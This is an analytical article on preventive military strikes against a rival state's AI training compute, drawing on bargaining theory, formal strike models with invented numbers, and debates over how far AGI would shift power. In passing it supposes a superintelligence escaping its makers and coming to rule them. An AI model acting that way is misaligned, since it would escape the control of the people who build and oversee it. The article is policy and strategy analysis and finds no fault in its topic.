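# Preventive military strikes on AI training compute and the role of perceived vulnerability

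## What a preventive strike on AI compute is, and what vulnerability means

A preventive military strike on AI training compute is an attack by one state on the chips, data centers or power supply that another state uses to train its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The attacker expects those models to make its rival dangerous later, although the rival is not about to attack. Most of the detailed writing on such strikes dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns the United States and China. It followed a wave of forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, might arrive within years. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises American officials to use a simulated scenario to rehearse when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project.

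Common sense suggests that a state will be more willing to strike if its leaders think the target cannot retaliate. Whether that holds for AI depends a good deal on what counts as retaliation and on which of several things people mean by calling a rival vulnerable.

### Strikes, wars and sabotage

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, defines preventive attack broadly in a chapter of the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He counts any action, by armed force or related means such as cyberattack, that a state takes to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. His definition is deliberately loose and includes assassinating researchers and psychological warfare as well as missile strikes. Questions about retaliation require a narrower definition, in which a preventive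 strike is an open use of military force, for a limited aim, against a capability that the attacker fears will grow. The standard example is Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

A government launches a preemptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel struck Egypt for that reason in June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War. A preventive strike comes from a longer-term fear of being the weaker party, perhaps in five years' time.

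Preventive war has the same motive as a preventive strike but goes much further, usually to defeating the other state's armed forces or removing its government, as in the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. A strike on a data center could lead to a war, but a government might order the strike in the hope of avoiding one, so the two risks need separate estimates. The literature does not always distinguish them. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses "preventive military action" where the earlier abstract used preventive war, but the low estimate is still for war.

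Covert sabotage aims at the same result without an open attack. The precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program while the operators struggled to understand why the machines were failing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI equivalents, such as hackers quietly degrading a training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Sabotage needs separate treatment because, as Mueller argues, threats of punishment do little to deter a state that thinks nobody will be able to identify it as the attacker.

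Finally, states attack infrastructure in wars they are fighting for other reasons. Mueller's example is a war over Taiwan in which China or the United States hits the other's AI sector to coerce or weaken it, and the 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf also came during a wider conflict. The damage might look the same as after a preventive strike, but a government already at war has accepted much of the risk of retaliation, so its choice of targets is weak evidence of what it would have done in peacetime.

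### Why the law separates prevention from preemption

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two exceptions: the Security Council may authorize force, and a state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states consistently do and accept as binding, has also permitted a preemptive strike when an attack is "imminent", according to RFE/RL's coverage of a UN reform panel that reported to Secretary-General Kofi Annan in 2004. UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN* records that the panel affirmed a right to act preemptively when an attack is truly imminent, and RFE/RL reports that it declined to widen the right beyond that.

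Imminence matters because outsiders can check for it. A paper from the Stanley Center, a US policy organization, notes that a state striking preemptively has to show that the attack it faced was real and close at hand, and that others can judge it afterwards if no such attack was coming. Observers can photograph massed troops and fueled aircraft, but they have no comparable evidence of what a government will do with power it does not yet have. Necessity is also harder to show when the danger is years away, because bargaining, sanctions and deterrence are all still available and force is hard to present as a last resort. And a general right of prevention would be open to every state that feared a stronger neighbor, including both sides of the same rivalry.

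A training run would almost certainly fail the test of imminence, since training a model is not an attack and its owner would still have to turn it into something usable. Some legal scholars have proposed a looser standard, not widely accepted, under which a state could act when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat. A government might try to justify a strike on an AI project that way. Governments also have an obvious incentive to call a preventive strike "preemptive", because that word is more respectable. The strategist Colin Gray wrote a monograph to distinguish the two terms after US officials blurred them in the early 2000s, though he saw a place for preventive war in US strategy.

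### Why training compute could become a target

Training a model means running very large amounts of data through it in batches and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, after each batch. The work is divided among thousands of specialized chips, which must exchange results before each new step, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore pack the chips close together, where there is enough electricity and cooling to run them all at once. They can link several sites with fast fiber, though this makes training somewhat slower and more complex, but few places can support the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Running a finished model for customers is much easier to spread across sites because one user's request does not have to wait for another's.

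Such concentration may not last, and Hendrycks and colleagues allow that AI development may need less centralization in the far future. While it lasts, a worried rival has a few large facilities to watch and a reason to strike before a training run ends. The new capability does not fully exist until then. Once the run is over, the developer can copy the model's files to other sites, so destroying the original building no longer removes the model.

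Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons a state might see a rival's AI development as a military threat. The rival might lose control of a very powerful system, which would endanger every state, or it might keep control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The main concern is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which might speed up weapons research of every kind. The possibilities they list include sensors that reveal submerged missile submarines and defenses that stop an opponent's missiles in flight. These are conjectures, but the fears they raise would still be hard to resolve by negotiation because of what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use the power it will have later.

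A government also has no motive for a preventive strike unless its leaders believe the threat is real, however exposed its rival's data centers are. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes between whether American superintelligence would disempower China and whether China's leaders think it would. It adds that influential people in China are more often skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence.

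### Retaliation and the power to carry it out

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and the terms for retaliation come from nuclear strategy. A state has a secure second strike when its nuclear forces could survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Submarines at sea and missile launchers that move by road serve this purpose because an enemy would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, to prevent or limit retaliation. Improving one side's counterforce makes the other side's second strike less secure. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could make an attacker highly confident of disarming a state that had arranged its forces well.

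Resolve is the willingness to carry out a threat, as distinct from the ability to do so. A government with hundreds of intact warheads might still decline to use one in retaliation for a destroyed data center, because doing so would put its own cities at risk. Mueller is certain that some attacks on AI programs would be limited or ambiguous enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but he thinks neither side could be sure beforehand which attacks would provoke one.

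The last term, counter-proliferation capability, is a state's ability to stop or delay another state's weapons or AI program by sabotage, cyberattack or force. The term comes from efforts to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. An attacker needs some of this capability for a strike to work, but the victim may also have it and use it against the attacker's data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this mutual exposure. They propose that rivals deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

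### The claim

The claim under examination is that leaders are more likely to order a preventive strike on a rival's AI training compute when they believe the rival could not retaliate with unacceptable damage, or could not disable the leaders' own AI program in return. The comparison holds everything else equal, including the shift in power that leaders expect from the rival's AI project.

The claim can be true even if strikes are very unlikely in both situations, so Burdette and Demelash's finding that the absolute risk of war is low does not count against it. They also judge that preventive war is more likely to be used to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This might be because a state that already has AGI thinks itself safe from reprisal, though there could be other reasons.

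Vulnerability is also a matter of belief. Mueller argues that for deterrence, the actual rate of progress toward AGI matters less than what decisionmakers think about it, and the same goes for a rival's weakness. If leaders wrongly conclude that their opponent's submarines are easy to find, the submarines' actual ability to hide won't deter them from attacking, and they will discover their mistake only afterward.

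The wording "could not" refers to ability. A leader who thinks the rival could retaliate but would lack the nerve is judging its resolve. That judgment may encourage a strike as much or more, but evidence that a leader made it is not evidence that perceived vulnerability caused the strike.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Writers on AI and war use "vulnerable" for at least four conditions, and they enter a leader's reasoning at different points.

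A rival is vulnerable to counterforce if its retaliatory forces could be destroyed. An attacker that believes this about its rival expects to suffer less harm if it strikes. This kind of vulnerability is part of the claim, but it does not cover every way of answering a strike, since a state without usable nuclear forces might still have conventional missiles or cyberweapons.

Vulnerability can mean that a strike could destroy the rival's compute. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, while Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively. Both could be right, because a state can lose any one data center and keep most of its capacity. The claim assumes this kind of vulnerability, because leaders who expect a strike to fail have little reason to launch it,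 whether or not they fear a response.

The rival may also be weak in the sense that it lacks the counter-proliferation capability to disable the attacker's own AI program. The attacker's belief in this weakness is part of the claim too, but how much it matters probably depends on what the attacker wants. A government trying to win the race needs its own program to survive, while one that is losing might accept the loss of both programs, an exchange Mueller compares to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen.

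The attacker may also expect to become vulnerable itself once the rival's AI has matured. This is the motive for prevention, which the claim holds constant. It can be strongest when the rival has no apparent weakness at present. Suppose a government believes that its rival will be able to track its missile submarines within three years. It may feel pressed to act now because its own deterrent still works, even if it fully expects that the rival could retaliate.

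Confusing these kinds of vulnerability leads to bad inferences and bad policy. The easiest mistake is to assume that a strike on undefended data centers would carry little risk of retaliation. Weak defenses make it easier for missiles to get through, but the risk depends on how the owner would respond, and a country with soft data centers can still have a secure nuclear arsenal. Similarly, burying or dispersing compute makes a strike less likely to succeed, but it does not protect the submarines on which nuclear retaliation depends, and it may deepen a rival's fear of what the protected project will produce.

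Historical cases have the same problem. When Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, the reactor was within reach of Israeli aircraft, and Israeli leaders feared a future Iraqi bomb. All three favored an attack, so we cannot tell from the raid alone which of them mattered. Better evidence would come from cases where leaders' beliefs did not all favor an attack, such as a government that feared a rival's program just as much and could have destroyed it, but expected to suffer serious harm in return.

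## When attacking a rising rival looks rational: the theory of preventive war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. Both would then be better off with any division that gives the stronger state between 50% and 70% than with war. The usual account of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it fears a rival's growth, does not explain why the two fail to reach such a settlement. A rising state has good reason to offer generous terms while it is still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such a deal, and much of the later theory starts from his answer.

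### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

To prevent war, a settlement would have to last. The rising state can hand over everything in dispute today, but once it is stronger it will want better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are good. This can happen even if neither government is mistaken or malicious. In Fearon's model, each knows the other's strength and motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid the destruction of war.

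The declining state also does not have to expect a later attack. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. His example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have had considerable leverage over oil. By the same reasoning, a government might want to strike a rival's AI project without believing that the rival plans any attack, if it expects the rival to be able to dictate terms once the project succeeds.

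In the formal version, two states divide a prize in every period without end. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes up once, from p₁ to p₂. Both states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, and a war costs the declining state c. Even if its rival concedes the whole prize in the first period, the declining state does better by attacking when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the size of the power shift. With δ = 0.9 and a war that costs as much as one period's entire prize, a state that would win 70% of the time today should attack if it expects its chance to fall below about 66%. Such a small decline is enough because the winner keeps the prize forever but bears the cost of war only once.

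Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive war, preemptive attack and disputes over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. In each, the amount a state could secure by force changes so much and so quickly that no believable offer can make up for it. Bargaining fails when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. The surplus exists because war is destructive, so when war would be more destructive, it takes a larger or faster shift to make bargaining fail.

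Fearon's model treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, and even a large one matters little to a patient state. Powell instead assumes that fighting permanently destroys a fraction f of the prize. For very patient states, a shift of Δ in the chance of winning then makes attack worthwhile when Δ(1 − f) > f. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough, since a probability cannot move by more than 100 points. In a conflict over AI, losing a data center is closer to a one-time loss, because its owner can rebuild, while nuclear retaliation against cities looks much more like permanent damage.

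States can never fully bind themselves, so the commitment problem alone cannot explain why some rivalries end in war and others don't. Fearon accepts this objection and says we should compare the size of the power shift and the cost of war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that nobody had reason to propose it. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that preventive thinking made German leaders much more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself.

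*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, however, Fearon doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence. His doubts suggest a lower risk, because they imply a limit to how far the balance of power could shift.

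### A two-period example

The role of vulnerability is easier to see in a smaller model. This illustration follows Fearon's logic, but its numbers are invented and it is not taken from him or Powell.

Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A war settles both. The declining state would win with probability p today and p − d tomorrow, so d is the shift in power. War costs it a in either period, and it discounts tomorrow by δ. If it attacks now, it can expect p(1 + δ) − a. If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole prize. Tomorrow the stronger rival has to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, which is p − d − a, or nothing at all if that figure is negative. Attack pays when

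p(1 + δ) − a > 1 + δ·max(0, p − d − a)

With p = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and a = 0.1, attacking is worth 1.23. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9(0.6 − d), which falls below 1.23 once d exceeds about 0.34. The declining state therefore attacks if it expects its chance of winning to drop from 70% to less than about 36%. The drop has to be far bigger than in the endless version because the winner here enjoys the prize for only two periods. These thresholds depend heavily on such modeling choices, so they are not forecasts.

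As the cost of war, a, rises from 0 to 0.33, the shift needed to justify attack rises only from about 0.33 to 0.37. A costlier war makes attacking today less attractive, but it also lets the rival offer less tomorrow, and the two effects almost cancel out. Above 0.33, attacking is never worthwhile, however large the shift, because even a state that expects to get nothing tomorrow does better by taking the whole prize peacefully today. A leader who lowers his estimate of the cost from 0.3 to 0.1 would therefore hardly change his mind about attacking, but one who lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 would start to consider a war he had ruled out.

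A leader has an added reason to attack soon if he thinks a rival's vulnerability is temporary. Suppose the attacker's losses from war would be 0.1 today but 0.5 tomorrow, because by then the rival will be able to retaliate. In that case, waiting is worth 1.18, so attacking today is better even if the chance of winning stays the same.

So far, the worst that could happen to the declining state tomorrow was losing the prize, an outcome valued at zero. Leaders who fear superintelligence may expect much worse, such as the end of their government or of their country's independence. Suppose that fighting tomorrow would be hopeless and that they value the peace they would then have to accept at −1. Waiting is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Attacking is worth 0.33 even at a cost of a = 1, three times the cost that previously ruled out war. This assumes that a state defeated today ends up at zero. If defeat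 also left it at −1 tomorrow, attacking at a = 1 would be worth only 0.06, and attacking would be better than waiting only at costs below 0.96. A government this frightened might attack even if it expected severe retaliation, so believing its rival vulnerable would make less difference to its decision.

Burdette and Demelash judge that states might be more likely to wage preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One reason is that a state with a monopoly may feel safe from reprisal. The example suggests that such a state also has the most to lose when a rival catches up.

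### A rule for a single strike

A war that settles everything is a poor model of a raid on a few data centers. A limited strike might fail, might provoke no response, and would leave most of the rivalry in place. A second illustration, again with invented numbers, fits that decision better. Strike if

q·S > K + r·L + m·M

q is the chance that the strike works, S is the harm it would avert, and K is the direct loss from carrying it out. r is the chance of retaliation, and L is the harm it would do. m is the chance of losing one's own AI program in return, and M is the harm from that loss. All of these are the leader's beliefs, and any of them may be wrong. The rule counts only retaliation the strike would provoke and leaves out harm the leader expects to suffer anyway.

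Different kinds of vulnerability affect different variables. Exposed data centers raise q. A nuclear arsenal that the attacker could mostly destroy lowers r, L or both, and doubts about the rival's resolve lower r. If the rival has no means of sabotaging the attacker's AI program, m is low. The attacker's fear of its own future weakness is part of S.

Suppose q = 0.5, S = 40, K = 2 and m = 0. The strike is then worth 20 − 2 = 18 before the leader considers retaliation. If retaliation would cost 1,000, he should strike only if he puts its probability below 1.8%. If it would cost 30, he can accept a probability of up to 60%. The table adds a much larger value of S and an intermediate case in which the attacker expects to destroy most, but not all, of the arsenal.

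| Cost of retaliation (L) | Highest tolerable chance of retaliation if S = 40 | If S = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, such as nuclear attacks on many cities | 1.8% | 19.8% |
| 300, such as attacks by a few surviving missiles | 6% | 66% |
| 30, such as a conventional or cyber reprisal | 60% | Any |

A lower r, L or m makes a strike more attractive by construction, so the rule is not evidence that real leaders behave this way. It is more useful for showing how far their beliefs would have to move. In the top row with S = 40, a leader who cuts his estimate of nuclear retaliation from 20% to 5% still has no reason to strike. He would need to be almost certain that his rival could not or would not respond. A leader who gives the strike less than a 5% chance of working should not launch it even against a helpless opponent. Multiplying S by ten matters as much as anything else in the table, and the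 size of S for AI is disputed.

The threat to the attacker's own AI program can be decisive when the other kinds of retaliation are mild. If L = 30 and r = 30%, the margin is 9. If the leader values his own program at 40, he should hold back when he thinks the chance of losing it is above 22.5%. If his program is so far behind that he values it at almost nothing, the threat to it hardly matters.

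*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar threshold for a nuclear first strike. The attacker's prize has to be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the opponent's arsenal before it can respond, D is the damage if that fails, and I is a cost the attacker bears either way. Because the arsenal is the target, π is both the chance that the strike succeeds and the chance that the attacker avoids retaliation. These chances can differ in a strike on a data center, since the attacker could destroy the building and leave every enemy missile intact. In the paper's AGI race, preempting means deploying AGI first, with no military strike, and a state that does so faces no second strike.

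### What uncertainty adds

Leaders may not know whether a rival's project is dangerous. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) makes this uncertainty central to its explanation of preventive war. It argues that most large, rapid power shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. Earlier scholarship had attributed such shifts to economic growth and treated them as enough to cause war. If rivals could observe a government's decision to invest perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter it and peace would hold. If the investment can stay hidden, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal only the finished weapon. Knowing this, its rivals may strike without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

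AI does not fit neatly on either side of their distinction. Companies build data centers for commercial reasons, and a foreign government can photograph the construction from orbit, but the photographs don't show what the chips are training or how well the work is going. A large build-out therefore doesn't prove that a state is trying to dominate its rivals, and a state that is holding back has trouble proving its restraint.

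A leader who believes a rival is weak also needs less evidence of danger to justify attacking it. If h is the probability that the rival's project really is dangerous, the expected benefit of a strike becomes h·q·S. With the earlier numbers (q = 0.5, S = 40, K = 2), a leader who expects no retaliation gains from striking once h exceeds 10%. A leader who sees a 30% chance of retaliation, with a loss of 30, needs h to exceed 55%. If leaders reason this way, states that look defenseless run a greater risk of being struck over projects that were never a threat.

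A government considering a preventive strike must also decide when to attack. Burdette and Demelash cite another formal study, Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), which deals with estimates of how close a weapons program is to completion. A government that waits can gather more intelligence, and the program may run into trouble on its own, but waiting too long means losing the chance to strike. With AI, that chance may disappear abruptly when a training run ends. A government that expects little retaliation can strike early on a poor estimate, but the more retaliation it expects, the more reason it has to wait until it is surer.

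In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst finds it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A nuclear program has to produce enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, but nobody has identified an equivalent point in AI development that both sides would recognize.

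An attacker can also misjudge its rival's ability to respond, and the rival may be unable to correct the mistake. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russia refused to compromise largely because its leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan knew more than Russia about the quality of its own army and Russian weaknesses in the region. But Japan could not just announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, a state that has secretly broken into an opponent's networks today might deter a strike by revealing its access, but the opponent could then shut it off.

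### Game models of the AGI race

RAND has published two sets of formal models of the race to AGI, and only one includes strikes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster, riskier one. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

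Accelerating against a slower rival brings an extra gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). When this exceeds the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. When c is larger than the extra gain, mutual restraint is also stable, but only if each country expects the other to keep to it. With made-up values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the extra gain is 20, so a shared cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 30 makes restraint possible.

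Neither country in this model can attack the other, so the model helps explain why a rival would not stop voluntarily, but not whether anyone would bomb its data centers. Abraham and colleagues also give the two countries identical payoffs and the same information. They list both assumptions as limitations, and both make the model much harder to apply to preventive attack, which usually involves one state that is falling behind and at least some doubt about how far ahead the other is. In a version with repeated rounds, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from ordinary progress then count for more. This suggests that cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI comes to seem close.

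*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes attacks in its model. Root starts with a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other. He then adds AGI breakthroughs that lead to "wonder weapons", repeated rounds, and the option of a strike. He calls the strike preemptive, though against an unfinished project it would usually be preventive. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions that could favor cooperation appear only when he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and proliferation.

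Much of this result follows directly from the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, sabotage is by definition each side's better choice whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off than if neither had chosen it. The two sides also choose at the same time, so neither can be deterred by how the other will respond. This may be a fair description of deniable cyberattacks, but it does not fit an attack that the victim might retaliate against with nuclear weapons, because fear of retaliation could lead each side to leave its rival alone. Root's assumptions therefore exclude that fear, even though its effect is what is in question.

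His finding about repeated rounds is more surprising, since repetition often helps rivals cooperate by giving each a chance to punish the other later. Fearon's discussion of preemption suggests one way repetition could fail to help. He imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future rounds doesn't protect either of them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Leaders would face the same problem if they believed that the first state to reach AGI could permanently disarm the other.

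Fearon doubts that this logic often produces war by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that one side would want to attack no matter what the two agreed. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely shrink the range of workable deals and so make other disputes more dangerous.

### States as single decision-makers

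All of these models treat a state as one person with one set of gains and losses. Fearon adopts this assumption deliberately, but notes that leaders may enjoy the gains from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The L that matters in the strike rule is the leader's own. A ruler with a deep bunker might set L lower than the country as a whole would, and one who expected to lose power if a rival won the AI race might exaggerate S.

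Governments are also divided internally. Powell describes domestic factions that cannot commit to a division of power at home and end up fighting another state, in a war that would not happen if the state were a single actor. A dispute over AI could involve a similar split, for instance between a military that wants to strike before a rival's training run ends and companies whose data centers would be exposed to reprisals. Neither strike formula accounts for such a disagreement.

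Even a leader acting alone may not revise his beliefs as the theory requires. If an opponent refuses to back down, a rational leader should consider that it may be stronger than he thought. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they very often changed their minds about an opponent's resolve.

Some wars are hard to explain with the theory. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that rising states should keep the peace in Fearon's and Powell's models, since they will be stronger later. Yet they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. The rising state in AI might likewise be the one that attacks, even though the commitment problem gives it reason to wait.

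## How large a shift in power AI is expected to bring

The case for attacking a rising rival depends on how much stronger the attacker expects that rival to become, and how soon. For AI, predictions range from a modest military edge to a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, even over a state with nuclear weapons. He contrasts this with stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, where a country that falls behind can make up for it elsewhere.

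In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a demanding definition of such an advantage, under which a state must be able to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and hold that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that this is possible. For AGI to bring it about, AI would have to improve itself so quickly that the first state to reach AGI pulled far ahead. That state would also have to turn better AI into military and economic power, and its rivals would have to be unable to catch up.

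A leader who gave each of these three premises an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it held, would put the chance that the whole argument is right at one in eight. A one-in-eight chance of losing national independence would still alarm most governments. A smaller shift in power could also motivate an attack. In the models in the previous section, a change of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning a war was enough, and in one case a much smaller change was enough.

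### Rapid self-improvement

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. If a better system does more of that work or does it faster, the next improvement comes sooner, and this feedback could lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this could happen through better software, better chips and more capacity to make them. They see the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on as arguably an early stage of it. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

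Expert opinion is weak evidence about something that has never happened, and a feedback loop can level off instead of producing an explosion. Suppose one round of automated research improves a system by 10 points on some scale. If each later round brings half the gain of the one before, the total improvement will never exceed 20 points. If each round instead brings 20% more than the last, the total is about 260 points after ten rounds and keeps accelerating. Heavy use of AI in AI research shows that the loop exists, but not which of these patterns it will follow.

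Some parts of the loop are also slow. Programmers can change software in an afternoon, but a chip factory takes years to build, and a thousand automated researchers may have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. Rendall and colleagues accept that the future course of AI capabilities is highly uncertain. Two governments looking at the same laboratory could therefore reasonably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion was coming.

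### Turning better AI into power

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, examines how a state's large lead in AI might affect three areas: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and the state's ability to understand its surroundings and adapt to them. Stronger claims involve "wonder weapons", crippling cyberattacks or, in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), new weapons of mass destruction. CNAS stresses that none of this would follow automatically from having AGI, because a state would still have to find uses for it that worked and were worth the cost.

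Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the fullest objection in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the university's Perry World House. The essay argues that war limits what even a perfect intelligence could gain, because armies try hard to be unpredictable and no amount of cleverness reliably beats an opponent whose moves can't be predicted. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even the best player loses about a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random.

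Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as a historical example. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but they also took an enormous risk. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but it could not have removed the risk. Current AI systems also fail at some basic tasks, and Weisiger expects that a newly deployed military AGI would have blind spots that a determined enemy could find.

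Speed might matter more than good judgment. Weisiger allows that drone swarms could overwhelm local defenses by acting faster than any human, or that constant surveillance could leave an enemy nowhere to hide. But in Ukraine the other side has found a response to each new use of drones, from targeted jamming to simple netting. Any system that gives one army a large advantage becomes its enemy's first target, so the army needs a steady supply of replacements, and factory output limits how much it can gain from better software. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass and deception, among other things, and mass requires large numbers of weapons.

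Weisiger considers cyberattack the area where AGI would most plausibly far outperform people, but he argues that even there it would have no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from outside networks. This may slightly understate the risk, since Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges on an isolated network, apparently because someone carried it in on a portable drive. But that attack needed human help and damaged one kind of machine at one site, which is far less than it would take to leave a country defenseless.

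Military success might not bring political control either. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength. People might resist even harder if they suspected that an AGI was writing the propaganda aimed at them.

These arguments rest on wars between humans of roughly equal ability, and superintelligence would break that pattern. Rendall and colleagues compare guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it is not evidence that any particular wonder weapon is possible. Weisiger has the better evidence about AI that is only somewhat better than people at planning and fighting, but neither side has much evidence about systems far beyond that.

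A lead in the largest models may also be a poor measure of military strength. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialized model that makes cheap drones more likely to hit their targets can matter more in war than a far more powerful general model doing harmless work. If so, a state could be behind in the race to AGI and still match its rivals in battle, and a strike on its largest training sites might do little to weaken its army.

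The winner would also have to control its AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped its makers might come to rule them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, argues that even a state with an obedient AGI might have to use it carefully, because some of the possible catastrophes would harm the state itself.

### Whether a lead would last

On the strong view, an early lead becomes permanent because the leader's systems would do better research than anyone else's and keep widening the gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a possible "phase change" after which the leading actor could hold or increase its advantage indefinitely, and cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on turning a temporary lead into a durable one. The leader might also use its lead to sabotage its rivals' projects, which would keep it ahead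 even if its own progress slowed.

Espionage could close the gap again. According to IAPS, American AI projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress. Knowing that a method works can save a rival years of failed experiments, and stolen weights would save it the training run as well. The rival would still need enough chips to use what it stole, and stealing one model would not enable it to keep up with the next.

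AGI is also only one of the things states compete over. RAND (2026) describes a "pentathlon" of related but distinct races, including one to benefit from AI militarily and another to adopt it throughout the economy. It warns that damaging AI incidents may persist, in which case the value of AI would depend on how far its benefits exceed the harm from accidents and misuse. A state that reached AGI first but handled it badly could lose some of its advantage to a slower and more careful rival. The rival could also develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, as *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to do regardless of how the race goes.

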